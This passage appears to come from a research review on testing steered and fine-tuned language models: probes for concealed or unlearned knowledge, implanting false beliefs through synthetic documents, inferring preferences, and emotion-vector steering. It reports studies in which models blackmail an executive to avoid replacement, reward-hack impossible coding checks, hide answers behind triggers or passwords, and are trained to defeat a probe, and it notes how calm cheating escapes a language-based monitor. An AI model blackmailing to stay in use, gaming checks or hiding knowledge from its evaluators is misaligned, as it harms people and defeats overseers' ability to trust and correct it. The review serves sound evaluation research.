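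When an edited model is later fine-tuned, finding the edit still in the weights is almost no evidence of whether it still works. Only a new test of the model's behaviour can settle that. A vector applied while the model runs has an advantage, because the developer can recompute it from the fine-tuned model.

The 69% loss does not prove that steering is shallower than training, because Glass and colleagues did not include a comparison with models that had learned to comply through fine-tuning and then went through the same supervised training. Compliance learned through fine-tuning might have faded just as quickly.

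## Testing what the model still knows and believes

A model that withholds the right answer can give the same wrong answer as a model that never learned it, so when a model stops giving the right answer, its behaviour alone may not show why. Added beliefs are also hard to test, because a model that has only learned to repeat a false statement may answer a direct question just like one that relies on the statement in all its work. Evaluators therefore need one test for knowledge that no longer appears in the output and another for beliefs that someone has tried to add.

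### Looking for knowledge behind a missing answer

Suppose a developer has made a model stop answering certain questions, whether by steering, prompting or fine-tuning. To find out if the answers are still inside, an evaluator can take these steps:

1. Ask the original model the questions in several forms and keep those it reliably gets right.
2. Record the altered model's hidden states on those questions.
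3. Train a probe to pick out the right answers, and score it on questions it has not seen.
4. Score the probe again where the knowledge was never present, either on questions the original model could not answer or on a model that never saw the material.
5. Check that the probe isn't simply reading the answer the model is about to give.
6. Move the hidden states along the probe's direction and see whether the model's answer changes.

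Evaluators are most likely to skip the fourth step. A probe can learn answers from its own training questions or from the wording of the test questions, so a score above chance is weak evidence that the model has the knowledge unless it also exceeds the probe's score on knowledge the model never had.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, prove that a model's hidden states can contain a fact even when its output reveals nothing about it. Suppose the final matrix $W$ maps some direction $v$ to the same number for every token. Moving the hidden state along $v$ then raises every logit equally, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 for "Paris", "Lyon" and "Nice" might become 7, 6 and 5. A network could therefore store the right answer along $v$ without affecting its next word.

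The general result allows the logits to differ slightly. Let $S$ be the fact, $R$ the last hidden state, $Z$ the next token and $C$ the text so far. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Then

$$I(S;R) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right), \qquad I(S;Z\mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\text{Var}(\mu_S)$$

Here $\mu_S$ is the average position along $v$ for each possible value of the fact, $N(\mu_S)$ measures how spread out those averages are, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the noise along $v$. When the hidden state moves one unit along $v$, $\varepsilon$ is the largest deviation of any logit from the common shift. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the output contains no information about the fact, however much the hidden state contains.

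The proof assumes that the noise follows a bell curve and does not depend on the fact. The two bounds also aren't quite comparable, because only the output bound holds the text fixed. The theorem shows that hidden states and output can differ in this way, but experiments are needed to show whether they do in real models.

### Hidden answers and erased ones

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted a forensic method called the Concealed Information Test. An examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and looks for a stronger reaction to it. Dingeto gave models multiple-choice questions and recorded the hidden state $x_{q,j}$ at the last token of each option $j$. For a set $K$ of questions that the model knows, each with $k$ options, the probe's direction is the average difference between the right option and the wrong ones:

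$$w = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{q \in K}\left(x_{q,\text{right}} - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\,\text{wrong}} x_{q,j}\right)$$

On a new question, the option whose hidden state lies furthest along $w$ counts as the one the model recognises. Ten known questions were enough to reach 82% accuracy on Gemma 2 9B. The signal was strongest in the middle layers and had nearly vanished close to the output, so probing only the last layer would have missed it.

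A simpler probe, for questions with two options, scored 98.5% by detecting the lie the model was about to tell and picking the other option. This wouldn't work with four options, because knowing which wrong answer the model will give doesn't identify the right one. When Dingeto trained the probe on honest answers and tested it on concealed ones, its accuracy fell to chance, but the contrast method passed the same test.

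The table compares ways of suppressing an answer. Chance accuracy is 25%. The last column gives the probe's accuracy on questions the model did not know.

| What suppressed the answer | Weights changed? | Right answer recognised | Unknown questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to answer wrongly, eight models | No | 70–87% | 28–40% |
| Fine-tuning to answer wrongly unless a trigger appears | Yes | 85% | 30% |
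| Fine-tuning to answer properly only with a password | Yes | 93% | About 30% |
| Circuit-breaking | Yes | 90% | About 30% |
| RMU unlearning, Gemma 2 9B | Yes | 39% | 35% |
| RMU unlearning, Qwen2.5 7B | Yes | 36% | 35% |
| NPO unlearning, Qwen2.5 7B | Yes | 38% | 35% |

Circuit-breaking is safety fine-tuning that disrupts a model's internal states when a dangerous subject comes up. Unlearning is fine-tuning that aims to remove particular knowledge. One unlearning method, RMU, pushes the hidden states for unwanted material away from their usual values. Another, NPO, trains the model to avoid the unwanted answers.

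In most cases, fine-tuning a model to conceal an answer left the answer about as readable as prompting the model to lie did. The exception was a model that Dingeto trained to imitate a weaker one, but recognition of its concealed answers was still 63%, well above the 34% for questions it did not know. So changing the weights was not enough to remove the knowledge, and the aim of the training mattered much more. When Dingeto trained Gemma to unlearn only cybersecurity, recognition fell to 34% in that subject, but it also fell from 91% to 68% in biology and from 76% to 51% in chemistry.

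The model seems to use $w$, the direction that the probe reads. Adding $w$ at the tokens of a wrong option made Gemma choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. Adding the direction that makes the option's letter a more likely output had no effect. Dingeto did not establish that the model needs $w$ to answer, so it may have other ways of choosing an option.

A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. The probe can't distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge the model never had, or show whether further training would bring the answers back. Dingeto also trained a model to defeat the probe. Recognition fell to the level for unknown questions, but the model still answered 71% of questions correctly when given its trigger.

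### A disputed case of unlearning

Reisizadeh and colleagues used a more powerful probe. At each layer of an unlearned model, they trained a new copy of the final matrix to turn that layer's hidden states into full answers. They trained it on 80% of the questions the model was supposed to have forgotten and tested it on the other 20%. The questions covered biographies of invented authors, BBC news and hazardous biology, and the models had 1 to 7 billion parameters.

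Nearly all the unlearning methods left more information in the hidden states than appeared in the answers. When asked the year of a party mentioned in a news story, one model answered 2004, but the probe at an earlier layer produced the correct year, 2005. Further training also brought back some of the removed text. NPO had cut the overlap between a model's continuations of news articles and the real text from 56% to 0.3%, but the overlap rose back to 42% after 75 training steps on a small part of that material. With a variant of NPO, it reached 79%, above the original level, so this training must have retaught some of the text as well as uncovering what remained.

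The two studies got different results for RMU. Dingeto's probe recovered almost nothing from Gemma and Qwen, whereas Reisizadeh and colleagues recovered a good deal of hazardous biology knowledge from Zephyr 7B, another open model, and more after RMU than after other methods. They argue that multiple-choice questions are too weak a test, since a model can lose the ability to rank the options while its hidden states still support a full answer.

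Their probe may also have supplied some of the knowledge itself. The new matrix has more than 100 million entries, and questions about the same author or subject overlap, so training the probe on 80% of them may help it answer the rest. For hazardous biology, a language model graded the answers and gave partial credit, which a probe might earn by producing general text about the right subject. The researchers compared their probe with the model's own output and with the model before unlearning, but not with a model that never saw the material. Such a model is easy to obtain for the invented authors, because it is the same Llama model before it was trained on the biographies.

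The disagreement is also smaller than it looks. Dingeto tested Zephyr too, and its recognition fell only from 91% to 46% after RMU, still well above chance. Some of the knowledge probably survived in that model, but the amount is uncertain because the control is missing.

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) show in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, on a much smaller scale, how an apparent recovery can mislead. They trained small networks to compress 16 features into four numbers and reconstruct them. They then trained the networks to stop reporting one feature, B, which the original compression had placed exactly opposite another feature, A. They measured success as the chance that an input with B scores higher than an input without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

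With the compressing part of the network frozen, suppression lowered the score to 0.50, and restoring a single number in the output layer raised it to 0.82. Another repair, which discarded the sign of the suppressed signal, made the output for B much larger, but mostly on inputs that lacked B, and scored only 0.16. Testing only inputs that contained B would have made this repair look successful.

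When the compressing part trained at the same rate as the rest, restoring the number no longer helped, and a linear probe's score on the compressed state fell from 0.87 to 0.51. More flexible probes still detected traces of B. The frozen network resembles a model under decoding-time steering, because the intervention cannot reach its hidden states. The network whose compressing part was trained resembles a fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning can weaken the representation itself but does not have to.

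### What a refusal leaves in place

A model may also know what it refuses to say. In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) passed hidden states from the earlier layers of Llama 2 13B's chat version directly to its output, skipping the later layers. This sometimes produced harmful content that the complete network would have refused to give. Because they counted any willingness to begin answering, their result is better evidence of where refusals arise than of what the model knows.

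Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DANGERLENS*, compared models that refuse equally often but were trained differently. They gave one copy of a Qwen1.5 model safety training on 1,000 examples. They trained another copy to comply with the same 1,000 requests before giving it the same safety training. Both copies complied with fewer than 0.5% of 320 harmful test requests.

The researchers then read the middle layers with the Jacobian lens, which refines the logit lens by estimating how a middle layer's state would affect the final one. They took the 20 highest-ranked words at four points in each answer to 800 prompts, and a language model counted how many named a relevant harmful goal or a means to it. They also retrained both copies on a few harmful examples. The table gives averages over three training runs.

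| Model size | Extra hazardous words per 20 in the previously exposed copy | Compliance after 200 harmful examples, safety training only | Compliance after 200 harmful examples, previously exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.07 | 19% | 25% |
| 4B | 0.11 | 33% | 45% |
| 7B | 0.07 | 43% | 47% |

Models with equal refusal rates can evidently respond differently to later training. However, the difference had disappeared after 800 examples in the 4B model, and it was smaller than the variation between runs in the 7B model.

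The internal result is weaker than the behavioural one. The internal difference is tiny, about one extra word in every 200. It persisted when the researchers used one lens for both copies, but with the ordinary logit lens it was smaller and vanished in the 0.5B model. Human annotators judged 107 of 110 explicit hazard terms relevant to their prompts. But Yang and colleagues read each copy's hidden states on its own answers, so some of the difference may come from slightly different wording. They also didn't first train a copy on 1,000 harmless examples, so they can't tell whether harmful content or just extra training made the difference.

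A prompt that forbids a concept can leave even more of it in the model's hidden states, because the prompt has to name or describe the concept. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, told three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters not to mention a concept, such as a white bear in a description of the Arctic. Llama 3.1 8B followed the instruction, but its hidden states still carried the concept. In an early layer, averaged over all tokens, a probe for the concept scored 0.79 when the prompt forbade it, 0.76 when the prompt asked for it and 0.16 when the prompt left it out.

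That is mostly expected because the probe read text containing the words "white bear". The score was still 0.66 when the prompt forbade only "a large white mammal living in arctic regions", but that description means much the same thing. At the last token, where the answer begins, the signal peaked in the early layers and then faded, unlike the signal for a concept the model was asked to mention. Across models and layers, forbidden concepts generally scored between requested and absent ones. The answers also stayed slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than answers to prompts that omitted it. These are correlations, and the researchers did not test whether the model uses the concept to avoid mentioning it.

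Only the white-bear study relies entirely on prompts. Most of the other evidence comes from fine-tuned models, so fine-tuning, like interventions at inference, can leave a model's knowledge in place.

### Whether a new belief has taken hold

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, developed a procedure for the opposite case, in which a developer tries to make a model believe something new. The procedure measures what they call belief depth, which has three parts. Generality means the model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it. Robustness means the claim survives scrutiny and argument. Internal resemblance means the model represents the claim as it represents things it really knows.

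They tried to implant 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Each came with several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. They compared three methods:

- **Prompting.** Claude wrote 20 system prompts, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, to make the claim as convincing as possible. The researchers used the most effective one.
- **Surgical editing.** A method called AlphaEdit changed the weights directly to replace one stored association with another, such as 350°F with 450°F for baking a cake.
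- **Synthetic document fine-tuning.** A language model wrote 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents that took the claim for granted. The researchers mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained a LoRA update on the result.

To test generality, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. None of these requests mentioned the baking temperature. Prompted models and models trained on the documents mostly relied on the false claim, unless it was blatantly false. Surgically edited models often repeated one part of the claim but did not apply it consistently. The surgical method may have been at a disadvantage because it works on single associations, and the researchers had to break a whole story into short statements to use it.

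The researchers tested how firmly models held false claims implanted by prompting or by training on documents. They told the model that it had been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense, asked it to find the error in a text that agreed with the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while models trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. Reasoning for up to 1,200 tokens also hardly changed a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's belief in six implanted claims.

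How similar the claims looked internally depended on how strict the probe was. A standard truth probe, trained on general knowledge, classified both prompted and document-trained claims as true and the real facts they replaced as false. But the model abandoned the prompted claims when challenged, so a probe can classify a claim as true even when the model has no lasting belief in it.

For a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and also tested 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every topic. The implanted true facts were a control, because without them the probe might only have learned to recognise synthetic training. The probe identified most of the false claims, including nearly all the prompted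 ones. The table shows the results for claims from document training.

| Kind of false claim | Example | Under challenge | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS | Usually held | Missed all of them |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf | Usually held | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Usually held | Usually detected |
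| Blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Sometimes gave way | Usually detected |

The results for recent events are the least informative about implantation, because the original model often favoured the false version already. Detection by the stricter probe doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the false version, because the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe may have responded to those words.

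A model's belief can also depend on the task. The trained model used the inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text. Asking the model directly about the law would not have been enough to reveal this difference.

How deeply the model believes a claim depends much on the content of the training documents. Making the 40,000 documents more varied, without adding any, hardly changed answers to direct questions but greatly improved the model's use of the claim in indirect reasoning. The size of the weight change mattered less. A rank-1 LoRA update did much worse than the usual rank 64 after one pass through the documents, but it implanted strong beliefs after ten passes. A deep belief therefore does not require a large change to the weights. The researchers did not test steering vectors, so this does not show that a constant one could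 produce such a belief.

The researchers also tested whether the document-trained models were only pretending. Telling a model to pretend that a claim was true worked well on direct questions but failed when the researchers also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. The document-trained models passed that test, so their behaviour differs from ordinary role-play.

### False facts supplied in the prompt

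Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to combine the flexibility of prompting with the depth of document training. They fine-tuned a model on documents about many false facts. Each document began with its false fact inside a special tag. They then gave the model a tag containing a false fact it had not been trained on, and tested whether it would believe that fact without further training.

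A response counted as belief only if the model acted on the fact and never cited the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the share of Qwen3 8B's responses that met this standard rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. In causal reasoning and rough numerical estimates, the model used most kinds of fact almost as often as models trained on that fact alone. However, it was easier to talk out of its belief, especially when the fact was blatantly false or concerned a recent event.

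The researchers used the Jacobian lens to count words such as "false" and "incorrect" in the middle layers. The original model produced many more of these words when the prompt contained a false fact, but the fine-tuned model handled false facts in the tag much like true ones. Fine-tuning may have made the lens less accurate, but that seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because models trained on one false fact still produced more of these words for other false facts.

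The original model's result seems to conflict with Slocum and colleagues' finding that a standard probe classified prompted claims as true. The studies used different models, prompts and readings, and Slocum and colleagues chose the most persuasive of 20 prompts. Still, both studies found that the beliefs of an ordinary prompted model are shallow. The apparent conflict is another reason not to rely on a single internal measure.

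The rule about citing the prompt can miss real belief, because a model may accept a report about a recent event and properly say where it came from. Sutradhar and Roger also tried rewarding the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the tag. This raised the measured belief rate, but as they point out, it may only have taught the model not to mention its source. In a 27-billion-parameter model that they did not train with this reward, about 90% of responses followed the fact but at most 20% did so without citing the prompt, so most of that behaviour was obedience to the tag.

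Their work qualifies Slocum and colleagues' conclusion by showing that the depth of a prompted belief depends on the model's earlier training. The conclusion still holds for an ordinary model. The new method needs extensive fine-tuning before the prompt can work, so it doesn't show that a prompt alone can install a deep belief.

### Applying the tests to steered models

None of these studies tests decoding-time steering directly. Such steering does not change the network's hidden states on a given text, so a probe can still recover any knowledge it could recover before. A developer who blocks a hazardous subject by penalising certain words has removed nothing from the network. Changing the logits also cannot give the network a new belief about a fixed text.

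Behavioural tests can still give a different impression, because they measure the network and the steering code together. Suppose steering code makes a model recommend baking cakes at 450°F. Once that number is in the text, the network treats it much like a false statement in a prompt. The results for prompting suggest that the network may use the number in later steps and abandon it when someone objects. But if the code keeps blocking the retraction, the system could pass a four-turn debate test even though the network holds no lasting belief. An evaluator can check for this by turning steering off and having the network answer the last objection in the same transcript.

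Activation steering does change the hidden states, so both procedures are necessary. A probe needs care here because adding a vector $\alpha s$ shifts its score at the steered layer by simple arithmetic:

$$w^\top(h + \alpha s) = w^\top h + \alpha\, w^\top s$$

The reading can rise or fall even if the network doesn't use the added vector. Dingeto's method avoids this at the steered layer when the code adds the same vector to every token, because every option's score shifts by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. In later layers, the shifts can differ because the network has already processed the vector together with each option.

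Where the evaluator reads the hidden states also matters. In the Gemma case, Ferrando and colleagues found that steering weakened the parts of the network that carry facts from a name to the start of the answer. A probe at the start of the answer might therefore recover less of a fact from the steered model than from one fine-tuned to decline equally often, even if both still hold the fact at the name. The evaluator should probe both places, but no study here has yet made that comparison.

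## Testing what the model is trying to do

An evaluator can check whether a model still knows a basketball player's birthplace against a known answer, but has no equally definite answer to check for when testing its goals. Researchers have not agreed on an internal marker that distinguishes an outcome a model pursues from one it only ranks highly when asked. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that probes trained to predict which outcomes a model will pick become more accurate as models get larger. But they trained the probes on the models' stated preferences between outcomes, so where those preferences differ from what the models do, the probes reflect the stated preferences.

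Behaviour has a different problem, which is that one action can serve many aims. Suppose a steered model starts threatening an executive who plans to replace it. In a simple account of the choice, the model makes the threat when

$$g\,\Delta P > k\,H$$

Here $g$ is the value the model's choices place on staying in use, $\Delta P$ is how much it believes the threat would improve its chances of doing so, $H$ is the harm the threat would do, and $k$ is the weight the model gives to harm. With $g = 10$, $\Delta P = 0.5$, $k = 1$ and $H = 6$, the left side is 5 and the right side is 6, so the model makes no threat. It will make the threat if steering raises $g$ to 14, raises $\Delta P$ to 0.7 or lowers $k$ to 0.7. Raising $g$ changes what the model aims at, raising $\Delta P$ changes a belief, and lowering $k$ changes how the model weighs the means it uses.

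A single decision can't separate these explanations, but a set of well-chosen ones can:

1. Write scenarios in which the outcome, the available means and the chances of success vary independently.
2. Record the model's choices, and ask for its beliefs in a separate conversation.
3. Find the preferences that best explain the choices, given those beliefs.
4. Turn on the steering, repeat the measurements and fit the preferences again.
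5. Use the new preferences to predict the steered model's choices in a different kind of scenario.
6. Block the usual route to the favoured outcome and see whether the model takes another.

The last two steps matter most because fitting always produces some set of preferences, even for a model that chooses at random or has only picked up a habit.

### Inferring preferences from decisions

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, inferred preferences from medical decisions. By "steering" they mean prompting. They gave four models details of patients and asked each model how likely a disease was. In a separate prompt, the model had to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision. If $p$ is the stated probability, the expected losses are

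$$L_{\text{diagnose}} = (1-p)\,c_{\text{false alarm}}, \qquad L_{\text{rule out}} = p\,c_{\text{miss}}, \qquad L_{\text{defer}} = c_{\text{defer}}$$

The researchers assumed that a model chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{-L}$, where $L$ is the action's loss, and found the costs that made its actual decisions most likely. They also asked the models what costs they used. The table gives the share of decisions that matched the lowest-loss action under each set of costs.

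| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs inferred from its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% |

The models described their own priorities badly, so asking a steered model what it is trying to achieve is a poor test. However, the inferred costs had an advantage over the models' own descriptions because they were scored on the same decisions they were inferred from. Some models also deferred almost every time, which is easy to fit but shows little about how they weigh a missed disease against a false alarm.

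When Yamin and colleagues told the models which costs to use, the costs inferred from the models' decisions usually moved in the right direction, but often by too little or too much. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, they moved in the wrong direction in a quarter of settings. Predictions that assumed full compliance had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvement in decisions. Predictions based on the costs inferred after prompting had a correlation of 0.91, but those costs were inferred from the same decisions whose effects they were used to predict, so the higher correlation is weak evidence of how well they would predict new cases.

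The researchers also gave the models the true probability of disease, which should change only a belief. Predictions that assumed this failed, with a correlation of −0.26. Allowing the costs to change as well raised the correlation to 0.75. When the prompt included a probability, the models acted as if deferring had become more costly. A steering vector meant to change a belief could have a similar side effect, so evaluators should measure both beliefs and preferences again after any intervention.

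### A steered attitude to risk

Activation steering can move an inferred preference precisely. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) offered Llama 3.3 70B a choice between 50 play-money tokens for certain and an even chance of $n$ tokens or nothing. Unsteered, the model switched to the gamble when $n$ reached about 125, whereas someone indifferent to risk would switch at 100. The researchers trained a probe to separate risky choices from safe ones and added its direction to the hidden states. By adjusting the strength, they could place the switching point anywhere from about 30 to 200, with an average error of about 2 tokens. Prompts gave much cruder control. Telling the model to be "barely" risk-seeking had no effect, while "slightly" made it gamble for prizes of 20 to 25.

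Such smooth control makes it tempting to say that the vector sets the model's attitude to risk. To check, suppose the model values $x$ tokens at $x^a$, where a lower $a$ means more caution. It switches when the two options are worth the same:

$$50^a = \tfrac{1}{2}\,n^a \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = 50 \times 2^{1/a}$$

The unsteered switching point of 125 gives $a \approx 0.76$, and a switching point of 200 gives $a = 0.5$. But no positive value of $a$ can bring $n$ down to 50 or below. A model that switches at 30 prefers an even chance of 30 tokens to a certain 50, although it would get fewer tokens even if it won. A willingness to take risks for more tokens can't explain that preference. At this end of the range, the vector must be doing something else, such as making the model favour the gamble for its own sake or choose whichever option is described as risky.

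Fan and colleagues' risk results come from one lottery with varying prizes. Testing the same vector on a different kind of decision, such as whether to buy insurance, would help settle what it changes. The researchers ran this kind of test for creativity and found that a direction trained on unusual uses for a brick also worked for a stapler, a paperclip and a bowl.

### Whether ranked outcomes guide behaviour

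Mazeika and colleagues made the broadest claims about models' preferences. They repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, drawing on a set of 500 that ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They then gave each outcome $x$ an average value $\mu_x$ and a spread $\sigma_x$ to predict the choices:

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

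$\Phi$ turns the difference in value into a probability between 0 and 1. The fit improved with model size, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, meaning that the model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Among the disturbing values, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it may deny this preference when asked directly.

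The researchers conclude that controlling outputs may not be enough, because disturbing values persist despite it. They are referring to training such as RLHF, which changes the weights, and not to steering. A disturbing preference in a trained model also shows only that training failed to remove it. Training may still have weakened or altered it.

Later work casts doubt on whether these rankings are goals. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, reproduced the rankings in seven newer models, predicting 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Judges who could not see the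 outcome preferred the work done for the higher-ranked one 51.2% of the time, no better than chance.

The models could have done better work, since the judges preferred the result 77% of the time when the prompt stressed how important it was to perform well. Prizes also had some effect, as work done for an obviously harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no stated prize. The null result has other possible explanations, for instance that the models didn't expect better writing to affect who won. Still, it is strong evidence against treating a consistent ranking as a set of goals. As evidence that rankings guide behaviour, Mazeika and colleagues report that the largest models named their top-ranked outcome in over 60% of open-ended questions, but those questions only asked models to state a choice.

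The rankings may not reflect a single set of values. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests a rule that any single ranking with random noise must obey. If a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it must pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule more often, and by larger margins, than sampling error would explain. If a model has several rankings and uses different ones in different contexts, a steering vector could change which one it uses without altering any of them. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier findings that how consistent a model's values appear depends strongly on how researchers question it.

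### Emotion vectors, blackmail and cheating

The best-known attempt to steer both preferences and harmful choices comes from Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write roughly 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they averaged the hidden states over the stories for that emotion, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed directions that varied a lot in neutral text. They do not claim that the model feels anything.

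To measure Claude's preferences, researchers had it choose between every pair of 64 activities and converted the results into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. The researchers then added an emotion vector at half the typical size of the hidden states, but only while Claude read the names of half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had a 50% chance of being chosen over another would then have a chance of about 77% with the "blissful" vector and 15% with the "hostile" one. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering correlated strongly (0.85) with how well each vector's activation without steering had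 tracked Claude's preferences.

These effects on choices are large, but what Claude's choices favour may not have changed. The vector acted on the words that described an option, so it may have worked much as adding "blissful" to the description would. A model that consistently picks pleasant-sounding activities would then choose differently while applying the same standard. Adding the vector everywhere except the options would better test whether that standard had changed.

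The team also steered the model in a test where it plays an email assistant at a fictional company and learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), an early unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of cases across a set of similar scenarios. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised that rate, and steering with the "calm" vector lowered it. Blackmail also became more common when the team weakened the "nervous" vector or moderately strengthened the "anger" vector. When they strengthened "anger" much further, the model revealed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage.

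In another test, the model had to write code that met impossible requirements, such as adding up a list faster than any honest method could. It could still pass the checks by exploiting a quirk in them, which researchers call reward hacking. Adding the "desperate" vector made this cheating more common, and adding "calm" made it less common. Subtracting "calm" produced cheating with outbursts in capital letters. Adding "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the written reasoning was methodical and showed no emotion. A monitor that looks for agitated language would have missed those cases, although it might still have caught the cheating from the code.

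### A new goal or a different view of the means

The blackmail results could mean that steering gave the model a stronger drive to stay in use, but they could equally mean that the model already had this goal and steering made it less reluctant to harm someone to achieve it. The behaviour under strong anger suggests a different explanation, because exposing the affair does not prevent the replacement. Steering may have shifted the model's choices towards hurting the executive, or such a strong vector may have disrupted its planning.

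Changing the scenario would help distinguish these possibilities. The table lists the results expected under each one when the vector is on, compared with the same model unsteered.

| Change to the scenario | Staying in use counts for more | Harm counts for less | Hurting the executive is the aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless appeal would work just as well | Makes the appeal | Makes the appeal | Still uses the affair |
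| Staying in use means abandoning a user's task | Abandons it more often | No change | No change |
| No replacement is planned, but blackmail would win a bigger budget | No change | More blackmail | Uses the affair, whatever it gains |

The published results don't include these comparisons. The cheating results fit the "harm counts for less" column at least as well as they fit a new goal, because unsteered models also sometimes cheat to pass the checks, and steering may have made that more acceptable. An evaluator could test this by telling the model that reporting the requirements as impossible counts as success.

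In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) proposes another explanation, that the emotion vectors represent what the model believes about its situation, such as that it has few options left, because people describe such situations in emotional terms. In the cheating episodes, the "desperate" signal rises as honest attempts fail and drops once the model finds any solution, even an illegitimate one. If this explanation is right, steering with "desperate" mainly changes the model's belief about its situation, and the model then does what it would do whenever it seemed to be running out of options.

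Peiris also points to Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which vectors for positive emotions increased destructive actions and vectors for negative emotions reduced them. A "perfectionist" vector, which represents a character trait, had the same restraining effect as "paranoia". A simple rule that negative emotions cause misconduct can't explain these results, although different emotions could have different effects. Peiris ran no new experiments. The lack of desperate language is weak evidence on either side, since a state can influence choices without appearing in the text. Asking the steered model to estimate its chances, or to bet on them, would test the idea more directly. If the estimates changed enough to account for the extra blackmail, a change of goal would not be needed to explain it.

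### When a model returns to the question

If a model has a goal, there should also be evidence of it when something diverts the model. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards something irrelevant. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B was asked to explain how to calculate probability while being steered with a feature for body positions. It began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sound explanation while the steering was still active.

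The researchers tuned the strength of each feature so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100, and used another language model to find and grade restarts. Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of responses and improved in 3.8%. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model and three Gemma models restarted less often, and each improved in under 1%. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart. The difference between the models may be due to their size, design or training. The measure doesn't count responses that drift back to the subject without an explicit restart.

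A control experiment shows that off-topic text alone is enough to prompt the large model to correct itself. McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic openings to the same model with steering switched off. It corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% in the matching steered runs, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half under steering. Steering therefore makes corrections less likely and less successful. Models can sometimes report injected concepts, so the large model could also be detecting the interference and resisting it, but the text is a simpler explanation. Similar corrections may occur under decoding-time steering, where an unsteered network also continues words it would not have chosen.

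Recent on-topic text may not fully explain why a steered model stays on the subject after correcting itself. With steering on, continuations scored 8.7 with no helpful opening, 30.4 after an on-topic opening of matched length, and 54.5 after the model's natural corrections. The researchers conclude that recent on-topic text explains only about half of the recovery. Their comparison probably favours the natural corrections, however, because it starts from episodes in which the model had already recovered. A test that turned off 26 features linked to self-correction gave firmer evidence that processes inside the model contribute. Restarts fell from 7.4% to 5.5%, whereas turning off random features did not reduce them.

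The model's tendency to answer the question thus partly persists under steering, as we would expect of a goal, but it is weak. In more than 96% of responses, the large model made no successful explicit correction. Instructing the model to get back on track if it wandered raised the restart rate to 31.7%. Fine-tuning the smaller Llama model on examples of self-correction also produced more restarts, but those restarts were no more likely to succeed. The training seems to have taught the model to write the words of a correction without making it better at recovering, though the researchers tried only one training method and never trained with steering on.

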